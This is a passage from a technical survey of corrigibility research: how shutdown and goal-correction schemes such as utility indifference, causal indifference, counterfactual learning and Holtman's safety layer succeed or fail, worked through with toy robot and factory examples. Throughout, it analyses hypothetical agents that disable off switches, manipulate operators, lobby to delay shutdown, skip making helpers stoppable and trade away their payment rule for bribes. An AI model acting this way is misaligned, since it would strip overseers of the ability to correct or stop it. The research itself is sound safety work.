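Whether an interruption counts as an override or an event in the world can depend on a small software detail. In the interruption task of *AI Safety Gridworlds*, an agent crosses a warehouse to reach a goal worth 50 points, and loses 1 point per step. The shorter route goes through a narrow corridor, where there is a 50 percent chance that an interruption will hold the agent in place until the run ends after 100 steps. The agent can prevent this by taking a longer route over a button that disables the interruption.

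In the original 2017 experiments, a learning algorithm called A2C learned to press the button. Rainbow, an algorithm based on Q-learning, was indifferent to the interruptions, but only after the researchers made a small change to its code. During an interruption, the agent might propose to go left while the environment executed "up", which kept it in place. With the change, Rainbow recorded the action as "up", so its estimate for going left didn't drop. If it had recorded "left", it would have learned that going left in the corridor often fails. It would then have treated the interruption as part of how the warehouse works, and would have had a reason to press the button.

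Langlois and Everitt ran a slightly altered version of this task and another from the same collection, in which the agent passes a bottle of whisky on its way to the goal. Drinking the whisky earns a small reward but makes most of the agent's later actions random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drank the whisky but did not disable the off switch, while Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy disabled the off switch and avoided the whisky.

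An algorithm can get both tasks right if its designers choose how to record each kind of interference. They can record the executed action when a person interrupts the agent, so that it ignores the interruption, and the intended action when the whisky interferes, so that it learns to avoid drinking. Recording the intended action is enough only if the interference depends solely on the current state and the action the agent selects there, so it wouldn't work for a supervisor who inspects the whole policy.

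A more recent experiment removes the agent's preference for longer runs, which avoids the need to classify interruptions. Thorstad describes gridworld agents that Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained in 2026 to collect as many coins as possible in whatever time they have, while choosing at random between shorter and longer runs. The agents came close to the best possible scores on both counts. Thorstad objects that choosing run lengths at random can sacrifice a lot of performance. If a run lasts two steps by default, but five if the agent presses a button that delays shutdown, the agent presses it only half the time, no matter how many coins it could collect in the extra steps.

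Some loss of this kind seems unavoidable for any agent that won't give up reward to stay on. But if an agent were fully compensated for the early shutdown, and pressing the button reduced its reward even slightly, it would never press the button.

### What each method needs

Current-RF optimization can handle shutdown as a change of goal if the agent is TI-ignoring, its reward function is private and state-based, and the designers have written a suitable U_S. By itself, it can't handle a power cut. The designers could avoid this problem by making the off switch install U_S, so that the robot drives to its dock and cuts its own power. The robot would then have no reason to disable the switch, but until someone used the switch, it would still have a reason to stop people from pulling out the battery.

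Utility indifference can cover all three kinds of shutdown, but the designers have to define the event carefully. If they compensate the robot for any loss of power, it has no reason to recharge, because it gets as much reward for a flat battery as for a full day's cleaning. If they compensate it only for the removal of the battery, it has a reason to resist an owner who shuts it down by remote control. A robot that plans ahead can include the compensation in its predictions, but one that learns only from the rewards it receives must be compensated before the power goes off.

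## Correction: accepting a new goal and preparing for it

Shutdown ends a robot's work, but after a correction the robot keeps working with a new goal. How well it does then depends on what it did beforehand. Suppose a cleaning robot knows that its owner may replace a function that rewards vacuuming with one that rewards mopping. The robot could simply not resist. It could also prepare by keeping its water tank full, and it could help the owner make a good correction, for example by reporting that the study floor is bare wood and would warp if mopped.

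TI-ignoring and compensated agents don't resist correction, but they have no reason to prepare for it or help with it. Until the correction comes, both rank their actions by the reward the old function would give if it stayed in force. Filling the water tank or keeping the owner well informed doesn't help the robot collect more dust, so neither action ranks higher for it.

### Using up what the new goal needs

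Suppose the robot can spray its water on the floor to settle the dust, which raises its vacuuming reward for the evening from 10 points to 10.2. If the owner installs the mopping function, the robot will earn 4 points under it with a full tank and none with an empty one. There is a 50 percent chance that the owner installs it just after the robot decides what to do with the water.

The TI-ignoring robot expects 10 points if it keeps the water and 10.2 if it sprays it. The compensated robot expects the same amounts:

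Keeping the water: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (4 + 6) = 10

Spraying the water: 0.5 × 10.2 + 0.5 × (0 + 10.2) = 10.2

Both robots therefore spray the water, and would do so even if the correction were 99 percent certain. If the correction comes, the owner has a mopping robot with no water.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein traced the problem to a minus sign in Armstrong's compensation. The payment subtracts the score the agent expects under its new goal, so anything that lowers that score raises the payment by the same amount. In the example, the payment rises from 6 points to 10.2.

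### Letting the shutdown equipment decay

Carey and Everitt note that a compensated agent may have no incentive to preserve equipment that it uses only during shutdown. Suppose the vacuum cleaner has a parking brake that stops it from rolling down the stairs once it is off, and testing the brake takes a minute of cleaning time. A robot that plans as if nobody will switch it off has no use for the brake, so it skips the test. It has no reason to damage the brake either, but the brake may wear out without anyone noticing.

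If the agent can use the equipment for something else, it has a reason to dismantle it. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* illustrates this with a game between a person and an AI. The AI's code forces it to obey a shutdown order, but the person can give that order only in certain states. The AI's reward function has a 10 percent chance of containing a sign error, and in half of those cases the person will lose 50 points unless they shut the AI down. When the AI shuts down, it receives the reward it would otherwise expect from that state onward.

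If the AI loses a little reward by avoiding the state with the shutdown button, it lets the person shut it down, and the person can expect to gain 0.9 points from the game. If it instead gains a little, perhaps because it can reuse the button's hardware or computing power, it avoids the state, and the person can expect a loss whatever orders they give. The safety of the design therefore depends on whether avoiding the state slightly raises or lowers the AI's reward.

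The paper's own fix gives the AI the utility it would expect if it avoided shutdown altogether. This has a different problem, because an exactly indifferent AI often has no defined choice. Requiring the AI to defer to the person whenever it is indifferent would settle the ties, but it would be indifferent whenever its actions could affect the chance of shutdown. Having to defer in all those cases would defeat the purpose of letting it act on its own.

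### Building helpers that can't be stopped

Soares and colleagues proved a general theorem that a compensated agent accepts any loss under the shutdown function for the smallest gain under the normal one. The vacuum cleaner that left the stop command out of a mopping robot's software is one example. A compensated or TI-ignoring agent writing software for heavy construction machinery won't spend any time making the machines halt safely when someone presses the button.

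Soares and colleagues doubt that a small change will fix this, because they also want the agent to pursue its normal goal fully until someone presses the button. Effort spent keeping its helpers stoppable takes away from that goal. Telling the agent to preserve shutdown above everything else wouldn't work either, as it might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. Someone has to decide how much preparation is worth, and both methods in effect give it no value.

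### Leaving the overseer misinformed

Carey and Everitt give an example in which an AI can manipulate its operator before the operator decides whether to request shutdown. In half of cases, the operator wants the AI to shut down. An operator who hasn't been manipulated requests shutdown exactly when they want it, but a manipulated operator sometimes fails to ask. Manipulation also earns the AI a small bonus under its normal reward function.

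The compensated AI manipulates the operator to get the bonus, then obeys whatever instruction follows. It doesn't try to prevent a shutdown request, but it also has no incentive to make sure the operator's request is the right one. The operator loses 4 points whenever the AI keeps running when they really want it to shut down, and averages −1/4 overall, compared with 0 if the AI always shut down. A TI-ignoring AI would also take the bonus, because it plans as if it will keep running whatever the operator says.

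### Rewarding preparation under the current goal

Designers can get both TI-ignoring and compensated agents to prepare for a new goal by rewarding preparation under the current function. If the vacuuming function also gave half a point for a full tank, the robot would expect 10.5 points from keeping the water and 10.2 from spraying it. However, the designers have to know in advance what the next goal will need, such as wax if the owner later wants the floors waxed.

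Hudson uses a penalty of this kind to deal with helpers in the extended version of the corrigibility transformation. The agent can refuse updates to itself or its helpers without penalty, so correctable helpers don't threaten its original goal. But it is penalized for creating any agent that isn't correctable, or that might create others that aren't. The penalty is larger than the biggest difference any choice of action could make to the original goal, so no saving of time or effort can outweigh it.

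Hudson proves that the resulting goal passes correctability on to every later generation of helpers, but the proof assumes a known list of the actions that create uncorrectable agents. Hudson does not give a general definition of such actions, but suggests, as a stopgap, counting any action that trains a neural network on an incorrigible goal.

Soares and colleagues had objected to penalties in general, arguing that an agent that still stands to gain from deceiving its programmers will look for forms of deception the penalty doesn't cover. They compare such penalties to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns bread. The objection has less force here, because an agent that can refuse updates to its helpers gains little from making them uncorrectable. But it could still save some effort by leaving out a stop command, so any gap in the list would matter.

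### Causal indifference

A more general reply is to make the agent plan for both outcomes without letting it gain by changing their probabilities. Jessica Taylor and Chris Olah developed this approach, which Carey and Everitt call causal indifference. If u is the current function and v the new one, the agent maximizes

q × E[u | do(no correction)] + (1 − q) × E[v | do(correction)]

The designers choose the weight q, between 0 and 1. The word "do" marks an intervention, meaning the agent evaluates each case as if something outside the normal course of events had caused it. The agent can't affect whether the intervention happens, so it has no reason to cause or prevent the correction.

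With q at 0.5, the cleaning robot expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7 points if it keeps its water and 0.5 × 10.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 5.1 if it sprays the water, so it keeps it. If q were above about 0.95, the robot would spray the water because mopping would count for too little.

*Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* (Taylor, 2016) shows how to imitate the intervention with a hidden three-sided die. Two of the sides have equal, tiny probabilities. One makes a mechanism hold the button up, and the other makes the mechanism push it down. Otherwise the button works normally. The agent's utility counts only the two rare cases, in which pushing or guarding the button has no effect. Before the button's position is settled, the agent gathers resources and postpones important decisions, because it will soon learn which goal to pursue.

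Causal indifference also gives the agent a reason to keep its helpers stoppable. Carey and Everitt's guarantee for ordinary utility indifference assumes that every best plan for the normal task leaves the agent able to obey a shutdown order. Their guarantee for causal indifference assumes only that at least one possible plan does, because the agent has a reason to look for such a plan. Both guarantees also assume that the agent's plans leave the person able to recognize when shutdown is needed.

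The intervention is essential. Suppose the agent used the same fixed weights but judged a plan by how well things go in worlds where the button happens to stay up. If an asteroid were approaching Earth, the agent could commit to pressing the button if, and only if, the asteroid hit. The asteroid would then have missed in every world where the button stayed up, so the plan would look excellent. An intervention holds the button up whether or not the asteroid hits, so the plan gains nothing.

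But Taylor describes two other problems with ignoring the normal causes of a button press. The agent acts as if the button's position had nothing to do with whether people want to press it. It might therefore bet that the button will go down without anyone touching it, and it would almost always lose.

The other problem is that people who find the button stuck may try to stop the agent by other means, such as bombs. The agent gives a lot of weight to worlds where the button is stuck, so it has a reason to prevent these attempts, perhaps by manipulating people in advance. Designers could promise never to use other means, but Taylor considers this brittle and unrealistic.

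Causal indifference doesn't give the agent a reason to keep people well informed either. In Carey and Everitt's example, the causally indifferent AI manipulates the operator just as the compensated one does.

This reply suits designers who would otherwise use compensation for shutdown, since they already have to write both functions. It is harder to use for corrections in general, because the owner may not know what v will be until they install it. A current-RF agent can't adopt this reply without giving up its defining rule, because it would have to score part of the future by a function it doesn't yet have.

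### Treating corrections as evidence

Everitt and colleagues discuss another reply, in which the goal never changes and corrections only give the agent more information about it. They call this uninfluenceable learning and describe two forms of it.

In direct learning, the goal is the intended reward function itself. If the cleaning robot thinks its owner is equally likely to want vacuuming or mopping, then like the causally indifferent robot, it expects 7 points from keeping its water and 5.1 from spraying it. It also has a reason to keep its receiver working, since a message from the owner would help it choose the right task.

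Under assumptions like those for TI-ignoring agents, a direct learner's only possible instrumental goal for the user's data is to make it more informative. This usually helps the user make a good correction, but Everitt and colleagues warn that the agent might also interrogate the user by force.

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, explain what makes a learning process uninfluenceable. They imagine a child who will become a banker or a doctor, depending on the answer of the first parent the child asks. Banking is worth 10 points and medicine is worth 1. If the parents always agree, asking either one reveals a fact that the child can't change, so the process is uninfluenceable. If the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose a goal by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process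 riggable.

A process can be unriggable and still open to manipulation. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays White or Black at chess, and its goal is for the side it plays to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two possible goals, so that it gets its reward if the other side wins. "White wins" and "Black wins" each still have a probability of one half of becoming its goal, so the agent hasn't made either goal more likely. But it can now get its reward by losing, which is much easier than winning.

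The other form of uninfluenceable learning is counterfactual. Armstrong and colleagues explain it with a reward function that someone will write down and put in an envelope in an hour. An agent that maximizes whatever the envelope then contains can write the function itself, but it gains nothing by doing so if it instead maximizes what the envelope would have contained if nobody had switched the agent on. In Everitt and colleagues' version, the agent predicts which reward function its users would have given it if it had followed a fixed, safe policy, and then maximizes that function.

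Armstrong and colleagues tested the idea in a gridworld version of the career example. Each move costs 0.1 points, and the father is closer than the mother. The counterfactual agent's fixed policy is to go straight to the mother, so her answer counts as correct. The standard agent follows the first parent it asks, and if it asks neither, it gives each career half weight. The last two columns show reward under the correct function:

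| What the parents would say | What the standard agent does | Standard agent | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the banker's money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | Asks the father and follows his answer | 2.45 | 5.0 |

When both parents would say "doctor", the standard agent avoids asking because the answer would leave it with a goal that yields less reward. The counterfactual agent can predict the mother's answer, so it goes directly to the stethoscope, acting on the correction before anyone makes it.

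### When a learner ignores a real correction

An agent that treats corrections as evidence may decide that a particular correction is poor evidence. This is useful if the user has made a mistake, but dangerous if the agent has. A direct learner relies on assumptions about how users behave, and it can't check those assumptions against the intended reward function because it never observes that function.

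The game in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* shows that an AI can ignore an order to shut down if its code doesn't force it to obey. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a form of direct learning in which an AI assists a person whose preferences it has to infer. In the game, letting the AI continue is worth either 2 points or −50, depending on those preferences. A sign error makes the AI believe that continuing is worth either 2 or 54. Continuing then looks better than shutting down under either set of preferences, so the AI ignores the order.

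Carey and Everitt also describe a CIRL agent that manipulates a person for a small gain, then tries to infer from their distorted answer what they really wanted. The person has three options, and manipulation moves their answer one place along the list. The person averages more than 2/3 of a point if the agent is right about the direction of the shift, and −2/3 if it is wrong. An agent that left the person alone and followed their answer would reliably earn them 2/3.

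A counterfactual learner doesn't need a theory of how users choose their corrections, but it must be able to learn what they would have done in circumstances that never happened. It may also ignore a correction that responds to its own behavior. Suppose the cleaning robot floods the hall and the owner forbids it to use water. If its safe policy was to stay in the dock, there would have been no flood and no ban under that policy, so the robot may keep using water.

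Designers therefore need a way to correct the learning process itself. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers who want an uninfluenceable one must settle a great deal in advance. This is a serious limitation, since people want to be able to correct an agent mainly because they expect to make mistakes.

### Combining foresight with openness to change

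Everitt and colleagues propose making the agent TI-ignoring about changes to its learning process. At each step, the agent evaluates the future with its current learning process and plans as if it would always use that process. It can then prepare for corrections that the process leads it to expect, and it has no reason to stop anyone from replacing the process.

If the learner starts to ignore real corrections, the user can install a process that always returns the currently implemented reward function. The agent then becomes an ordinary TI-ignoring agent and stops preparing for corrections.

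Designers could probably build a similar combination with utility indifference by compensating the agent whenever someone replaces its learning process. The agent would then have to estimate what it would earn under both the old and new processes.

In both versions, the agent still has no reason to prepare for a change to the learning process itself. The cleaning robot would save its water in case the owner wanted the floors mopped. But if the owner could replace the learning process only through a maintenance port, the robot would have no reason to stop the port from rusting.

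## Where compensation fails

Unlike a TI-ignoring agent, a compensated agent has to work out what a correction is worth, so it can fail in additional ways. For instance, the compensation may be the wrong size, or the agent may find a way to increase it.

### Payments of the wrong size

In the four-agent example, the cleaning robot faces a 50 percent chance of correction, loses 0.4 points if it interferes, and should receive a payment of 10 − 4 = 6 points. An error of 1 point changes what the robot does:

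| Payment | Proceed | Avoid correction | Cause correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.5 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| 6 | 10 | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 7 | 10.5 | 9.6 | 10.6 |

This robot neither resists nor seeks the correction as long as the compensation is off by no more than 0.8 points. In general, if the robot loses c points by interfering and the correction has probability p, it resists once the compensation is more than c/p too low, and seeks the correction once the compensation is more than c/(1 − p) too high. If the correction were 90 percent likely, compensation 0.45 points too low would make the robot resist. Soares and colleagues likewise note that the less an agent loses by manipulation, the more exact the balance has to be.

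A payment based on better information than the robot has can also be the wrong size. Suppose the robot wrongly believes that mopping will earn it 8 points. If the payment is calculated from that belief, it is 2 points, and the robot still expects 10 in total. But if a separate program accurately estimates that mopping will earn 4 points and sets the payment at 6, the robot expects 8 + 6 = 14 points from a correction and tries to bring one about.

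Compensation can also fail when the payment is calculated at the wrong time. In the simulated car factory, Holtman tried having the agent calculate the payment from the state one step too early, before its last action. If that action produced 9 petrol cars, they count as 18 points under the old reward function and −18 under the new one, so the payment includes an unintended bonus of 36. Later rewards count for less in the simulation, so the bonus is worth more if the button is pressed earlier. The agent lobbied for an earlier press when each lobbying action could move it by a full step or more, but not when the action could move it by only half a step or less.

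Besides having the agent calculate the compensation itself, designers can make interference so difficult that small errors in the compensation don't matter. Holtman suggests a stop mechanism in which the agent keeps its normal reward function only while it receives regular messages from a control center, signed with a secret key. People stop the agent by no longer sending the messages. To keep running, the agent would have to break the encryption or steal the key, which should take far more effort than it could justify by the gain from slightly wrong compensation.

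### Managing the news

Compensation can make the agent's expected utility the same whether or not its button is pressed and still give the agent a reason to get the button pressed. In the shutdown model of Soares and colleagues, the compensation is E[U_N | no press] minus E[U_S | press], so it depends on how well things are expected to go when nobody presses the button.

Suppose a robot switches on a machine that works half the time. The machine is worth 10 points under U_N if it works and nothing if it fails, so the robot expects 5 points. For 1 point, the robot can add a device that presses its shutdown button exactly when the machine fails.

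With the device in place, the button stays up only if the machine works, so E[U_N | no press] is 10 − 1 = 9. If shutting down earns s points, the payment is 9 − s, so the robot also gets s + (9 − s) = 9 points after a press. Its expected score rises from 5 to 9, although the machine still fails half the time. Measured by U_N alone, the outcome is worse, because the device uses up a point.

The agent can therefore improve its score by making sure that something presses the button whenever the outcome is bad. In Soares and colleagues' example, the agent gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. It can raise its expected score from 5 to 10 by building a small arm that presses the button on tails.

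They compare this to "managing the news", a phrase from the philosopher David Lewis's criticism of evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what it would be evidence for, even if the action wouldn't cause it. Benja Fallenstein, a coauthor of the paper, analyzed the problem in 2014 under the name "infinite improbability drive". An agent buys a lottery ticket and builds a device that presses the button unless the ticket wins. If the ticket costs 1 point and has a one-in-a-million chance of winning 1,000, the agent loses about 1 point on average. But it scores the plan at 999, because it considers only the worlds where the button stays up, and in those the ticket wins. The chance of winning doesn't affect the score, so the agent acts as if it could make any unlikely event happen.

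An agent that can't reach its own button might commit itself to doing damage whenever it gets bad news, so that people press the button for it. It also has a reason to manipulate people who tend to press the button after good news. If they always shut the robot down when its machine works, the button is left unpressed only when the machine fails, so the robot expects 0 points. It could raise that back to 5 by getting them to stop doing this.

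A payment calculated from the history the agent has actually reached removes this motive. By the time the device presses the button, the machine has failed and the robot has spent its point, so the most it could still expect under U_N is −1. The payment is then −1 − s, and the robot gets s + (−1 − s) = −1 after a press. Before switching on the machine, it expects

0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × (−1) = 4

This is less than the 5 points it expects without the device, so it doesn't build the device. It also can't gain by refusing to look at the machine, because the press itself reveals that the machine has failed.

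Armstrong and O'Rourke's corrective reward works this way, and so does Armstrong's earlier method, in which a random event has a tiny chance of blocking the signal. The earlier method compares a press that takes effect with one that the random event blocks, and the machine has failed in both cases. The protection lasts only while the agent can't influence the random event. If it could, it might arrange for the signal to get through except when it wins the lottery, and the improbability drive would work again.

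Holtman tested both kinds of payment in the car factory. The agent could take a gamble that either doubled that step's production or reduced it to nothing. Taking the gamble also built a small arm, at no extra cost, that pressed the button if the agent lost. The agents responded as follows:

| Chance of winning | No payment | Payment that assumes no press | Payment from the state reached |
|---|---|---|---|
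| 30% or 40% | Refuses | Gambles | Refuses |
| 50% | Refuses | Gambles | Indifferent |
| 60% | Refuses | Gambles | Gambles |
| 70% | Gambles | Gambles | Gambles |

The agent in the last column considers only the odds. It still builds the arm when the odds are good, because the gamble includes the arm and building it uses no resources. If building the arm used resources and the agent could take the same gamble without it, the agent would not build the arm.

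With Armstrong's random event, the agent may still make strange bets. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that an agent that behaves as if an event could never happen will bet against it at any odds. An agent that plans as if the random event will always block the signal might therefore stake everything it owns on that outcome, and would almost certainly lose.

### Distorting the estimates

The compensation depends on the robot's estimates of the reward it would get from vacuuming and from mopping. The robot can increase the compensation by making its software predict more reward from vacuuming or less from mopping.

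Suppose the robot knows that a correction is coming and can edit its prediction software. The edited software would predict 12 points from vacuuming and 3 from mopping, so the compensation would rise from 6 to 9. The robot decides whether to make the edit using its present software, which predicts that mopping will earn 4 points. The robot therefore expects 4 + 9 = 13 points with the edit and 4 + 6 = 10 without it.

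Armstrong, who described this problem, pointed out that the agent will have to rely on the edited software afterwards, so it has a reason not to ruin it completely. But the agent can still gain from a moderate distortion. If the edit caused the robot to lose 1 point of mopping through bad decisions, the robot would still expect 12 points.

Armstrong's solution, which he called "double corrigibility", is to compensate the agent a second time. (At the time, he used "corrigibility" for what other researchers call utility indifference.) When an action changes the prediction software, the agent receives the total compensation it would have expected without the change, minus the total it expects with the change. It calculates both totals with the old software. In the example, the second compensation is 6 − 9 = −3, which brings the value of the edit back down to 10 points. The robot can still improve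 its software for other reasons, such as finding dust more quickly.

This second compensation term is harder to apply than the first. Almost any action might change what the robot learns, and therefore its later predictions, so the term must be included in every decision. The total compensation must also be finite, and the method blocks only the gains that the present software can predict.

Hudson's corrigibility transformation avoids much of the problem because it doesn't use an estimate of what the new goal will be worth. The agent also receives its reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out, so an edit to its predictions comes too late to raise the reward for that action, and the agent gives no weight to later rewards.

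An agent can also shift the estimates by changing the world. In Holtman's car factory, for example, the sabotage device lowers the agent's estimate of the new function's value. Designers could shield the agent's computer and surround it with noise generators so that no device could detect which function it contained. But an agent with mistaken beliefs about physics might think it could build a detector that worked anyway. Its estimate would then fall and its compensation would rise, even though the real device would do nothing.

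Holtman's better solution changes how the agent estimates what the new function is worth. The agent imagines a version of itself that acts on the new function but still physically contains the original combined one. Nothing sets off the detector, even in this imagined world.

### Events without a payment

Compensation makes an agent indifferent to every way of causing or preventing a particular event, so the designers don't have to list those ways. Penalties for interference would require such a list, and Hudson warns that an AI may notice methods that people missed. But the designers still have to specify the event, and a definition broad enough to cover reprogramming through the owner's maintenance port might also remove a robot's reason to stop a thief from reprogramming it.

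Holtman's signed messages help with shutdown because any loss of messages counts as a button press, whether the owner switched off the transmitter or someone cut a cable. The robot gets the compensation in each case, and nobody has to predict the cause. However, this also gives the robot less reason to keep its antenna working.

The formula of Soares and colleagues also divides by zero when the agent is certain of a button press, because there are then no worlds without a press to average over. Armstrong's quantum measurement prevents this. Holtman's simulated agent predicts the press perfectly, so it often faces this problem. When the simulator replaced the undefined value with zero, the agent lobbied to delay the press. No other constant would have produced the right balance either.

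The corrective reward avoids this without a random event. The agent calculates what it could earn from its current state if the old reward function were still in force. It can do this even if it is certain that the old function is gone, just as the owner of a closed shop can estimate what the shop would have earned by staying open.

### Deleting the payment

An agent loses nothing by deleting Armstrong and O'Rourke's corrective reward, because their formula subtracts what the agent will actually receive under the new function. The compensation therefore makes up for any damage the agent does to its own later behavior.

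Suppose the cleaning robot alters its software so that it will mop badly after the correction and earn 1 point instead of 4. The compensation rises from 6 to 9, and the total is still 10. The robot has no reason either to damage its software or to avoid damaging it, so it might delete its mopping code to free some memory. In Armstrong's original scheme, the same effect means that an AI able to modify itself has no reason to keep its shutdown function.

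The small bonus ε that Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest gives the robot a reason to keep the code. If ε is 0.01, the robot expects 10.04 points after a correction if its software is intact and 10.01 if it has damaged the software. This protection is weak because any saving worth more than 0.03 points would outweigh it.

The robot wouldn't give up 0.4 points to cause a correction unless ε were above 0.2. But this limit depends on the units of the new function, so with the bonus the owner can no longer choose those units freely. If the owner's function gave 400 points for an evening of mopping instead of 4, an ε of 0.01 would add 4 points to the corrected branch. The robot would then expect 12 points from proceeding and 13.6 from causing the correction. If the function gave −400 points for the same evening, the robot would expect 8 from proceeding and 9.6 from avoiding its owner.

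Holtman tested a related compromise by giving the car factory agent only 90 percent of the compensation. The agent then had some interest in what would happen after the button press, so when it built a second assembly line, it chose a version that would obey a stop signal. But it also lobbied to delay the press, because the press now meant a small loss.

### A payment that the agent has reason to protect

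Holtman's 2019 safety layer gives the agent a reason to protect the payment without a bonus of this kind. The layer combines R_N, the reward function for normal operation, with R_S, the function that applies after a button press. The agent's reward is

R_N before the press

R_S + f in the step just after the press

R_S in all later steps

The compensation f is the value an R_N agent could expect from the current state, minus the value an R_S agent could expect from it.

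The subtracted value is what an agent with an intact R_S would earn, even if the real agent will earn less. If the cleaning robot damages its mopping code, the compensation stays at 10 − 4 = 6, because an intact robot would earn 4 points from mopping. The damaged robot earns only 1 point, so it expects 1 + 6 = 7 after a correction instead of 10. This gives it a reason to keep the code intact.

Holtman proves that the agent has this incentive as long as there is some chance of a button press and the altered agent would otherwise still behave corrigibly. In a simulation, R_S gave a petrol car −2 points, and the agent could change that value. It was indifferent to raising the value to 0.5, because electric cars would still score higher at 1 point, but it would not raise the value to 1 or more.

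The incentive covers the agent's goal but not its equipment. Even an intact mopping robot would earn no reward with an empty water tank, so emptying the tank still increases the compensation. Holtman therefore adds a penalty of 10,000 points to R_N for any state in which an R_S agent couldn't earn a set minimum. In one simulation, a fault would stop the factory from making electric cars after the button press, and the agent could prevent this by building one fewer car. It did so only when the penalty was in place.

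Soares and colleagues concluded that a compensated agent doesn't preserve its shutdown behavior. Holtman attributes part of that result to their model, which places the agent's utility function outside the world. Nothing can change the function there, so the agent has no reason to protect it. In Holtman's model, the reward function is part of the world, and the agent or anything else can alter it.

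By the same kind of backward reasoning that shows compensated and TI-ignoring agents choosing alike, Holtman proves that the agent acts as an R_N agent would before the press and as an R_S agent would after it. The basic version of the proof needs three conditions:

- The agent always has a best action that leaves its reward function unchanged.
- The reward functions score a state in the same way whichever function the agent contains.
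- The rest of the world also responds in the same way whichever function the agent contains.

With the improved calculation that defeats the sabotage device, Holtman needs only the condition that the agent can keep its reward function unchanged.

The proof doesn't show that the layer works when an agent can distort its own estimates, because the model puts the reward function inside the world but leaves the agent's planning and prediction software outside it. Holtman expects the same kind of proof to work with more of the agent's software inside the world, but doesn't give one.

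The layer's treatment of helpers also rests partly on an assumption. Suppose the agent builds a helper that makes only petrol engines. R_S penalizes finished petrol cars but not engines, so the agent has no direct reason to make the helper stoppable. Holtman assumes that advanced agents will usually want to be able to stop and redirect their helpers, because they can't be sure which subgoals they will need later. This seems plausible, but it is much weaker than a proof.

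*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can make an agent that maximizes its total reward meet all five of Soares and colleagues' criteria throughout a certain class of environments. In these environments, the agent can switch itself off, and can also permanently replace all its later rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any normal reward.

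This result doesn't seem to contradict Holtman's proof, because Holtman's agent judges the replacement by the agent's current reward function and gives the constant no weight. But the result does apply to a compensated agent that counts whatever reward it receives, like the cleaning robot that expected 99.6 points from rewriting its own function. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* proposes several reward functions in a strict order of priority, so that the agent considers its task only after meeting the safety requirements.

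### Hostile environments

Holtman illustrates the limits of the safety layer with an unstoppable weasel that chews the wiring in the agent's computer and scrambles the reward function. Nothing the agent can do would keep the function intact, so the proof doesn't apply, and no other design could make an agent corrigible in this world either.

Bribery is a subtler threat. The car factory agent accepted six extra petrol cars in return for deleting its payment rule. An agent that foresees such an offer may also behave badly before it arrives. In one simulation, where each lobbying action could shift the button press by 1.5 steps, the agent lobbied for an earlier press in its first two steps, while its payment rule was still in place, and then accepted the bribe. It lobbied so that its altered successor's actions, once the successor was in control, would score as well as possible under the original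 function.

Holtman finds it encouraging that the agent tries to limit the damage from a successful attack in this way, but leaves open whether a clever attacker could use this behavior against the agent's owners. Designers could also reward the agent for raising an alarm when it expects to lose its reward function. Even without that reward, an agent under attack might call for help if doing so made the attack less likely to succeed.

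## Where judging by today's function fails

A current-RF agent receives no compensation, so it can't exploit an error in the amount. But all its choices depend on its present reward function and its predictions. It fails when that function is wrong or receives false information, and it may also damage the function by accident.

### A wrong starting function

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that removing an agent's reason to tamper doesn't give it a good reward function. Suppose the vacuum cleaner earns points for anything it scrapes off the floor, including varnish. A TI-considering robot strips the varnish and keeps its owner from fixing the mistake. A TI-ignoring robot accepts the fix, but until then it strips varnish as fast as it can. The damage grows with the time between the owner's checks, and checking only once a day may be too late to save any of the varnish.

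The best response is to use a TI-ignoring agent, correct it early without relying on its help, and keep it from taking irreversible actions until people have observed how it behaves.

A small error in the function need not grow into a large one. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, consider a perfectly rational agent that judges the future by its present utility function. If that function is wrong by at most ε per step, the agent may overrate a bad plan by ε at each step and underrate a good one by the same amount. With a discount factor γ, its total loss is therefore at most

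2ε/(1 − γ)

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the agent loses at most 0.2 out of a possible 10, and being able to modify itself doesn't increase this limit.

However, ε is the largest error in any situation. A function that scores dust perfectly but varnish very inaccurately has a large ε, so the bound is weak. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that the true reward is too complex to codify exactly, so the agent has to optimize an approximation that contains such errors.

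Even a correct function can give a TI-considering agent a reason to influence its overseers. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) considers an agent that wants people to be well off and sees no value in being corrected. It has no reason to destroy humanity, but it may gain by influencing the few people who can override it. If ten people out of a million hold that power and everyone's welfare counts equally, reducing their welfare to zero would lower the total by only one part in 100,000. The agent would accept that loss if it expected an override to lower the total by more. Clark notes that researchers dispute how common such agents are, and that an agent unsure of its goal may prefer to defer to people.

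### When others can read the function

The guarantees for both versions of current-RF optimization assume that the reward function is private. If others can read and respond to it, the agent may want to change its reward function to convince them that it will cooperate.

The Prisoner's Dilemma shows how this could happen. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Defecting therefore raises a player's own score by 1 point and lowers the other player's by 2, whatever the other player does.

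Suppose a cleaning robot's function counts only its own points. Before they play, the other player reads this function and decides to cooperate only if the function would make the robot cooperate. The robot can keep its function or install one that rewards cooperation. It expects these points by its current function:

| | Keeps its function | Installs the cooperative function |
|---|---|---|
| TI-considering agent | 1 | 2 |
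| TI-ignoring agent | 1 | 3 |

Both agents have a reason to rewrite the function. The TI-ignoring agent expects 3 points because it predicts that the other player will cooperate and assumes that it will itself still defect. But it will follow its new function, cooperate and get 2. Either agent may also resist a correction that would make other players treat it worse.

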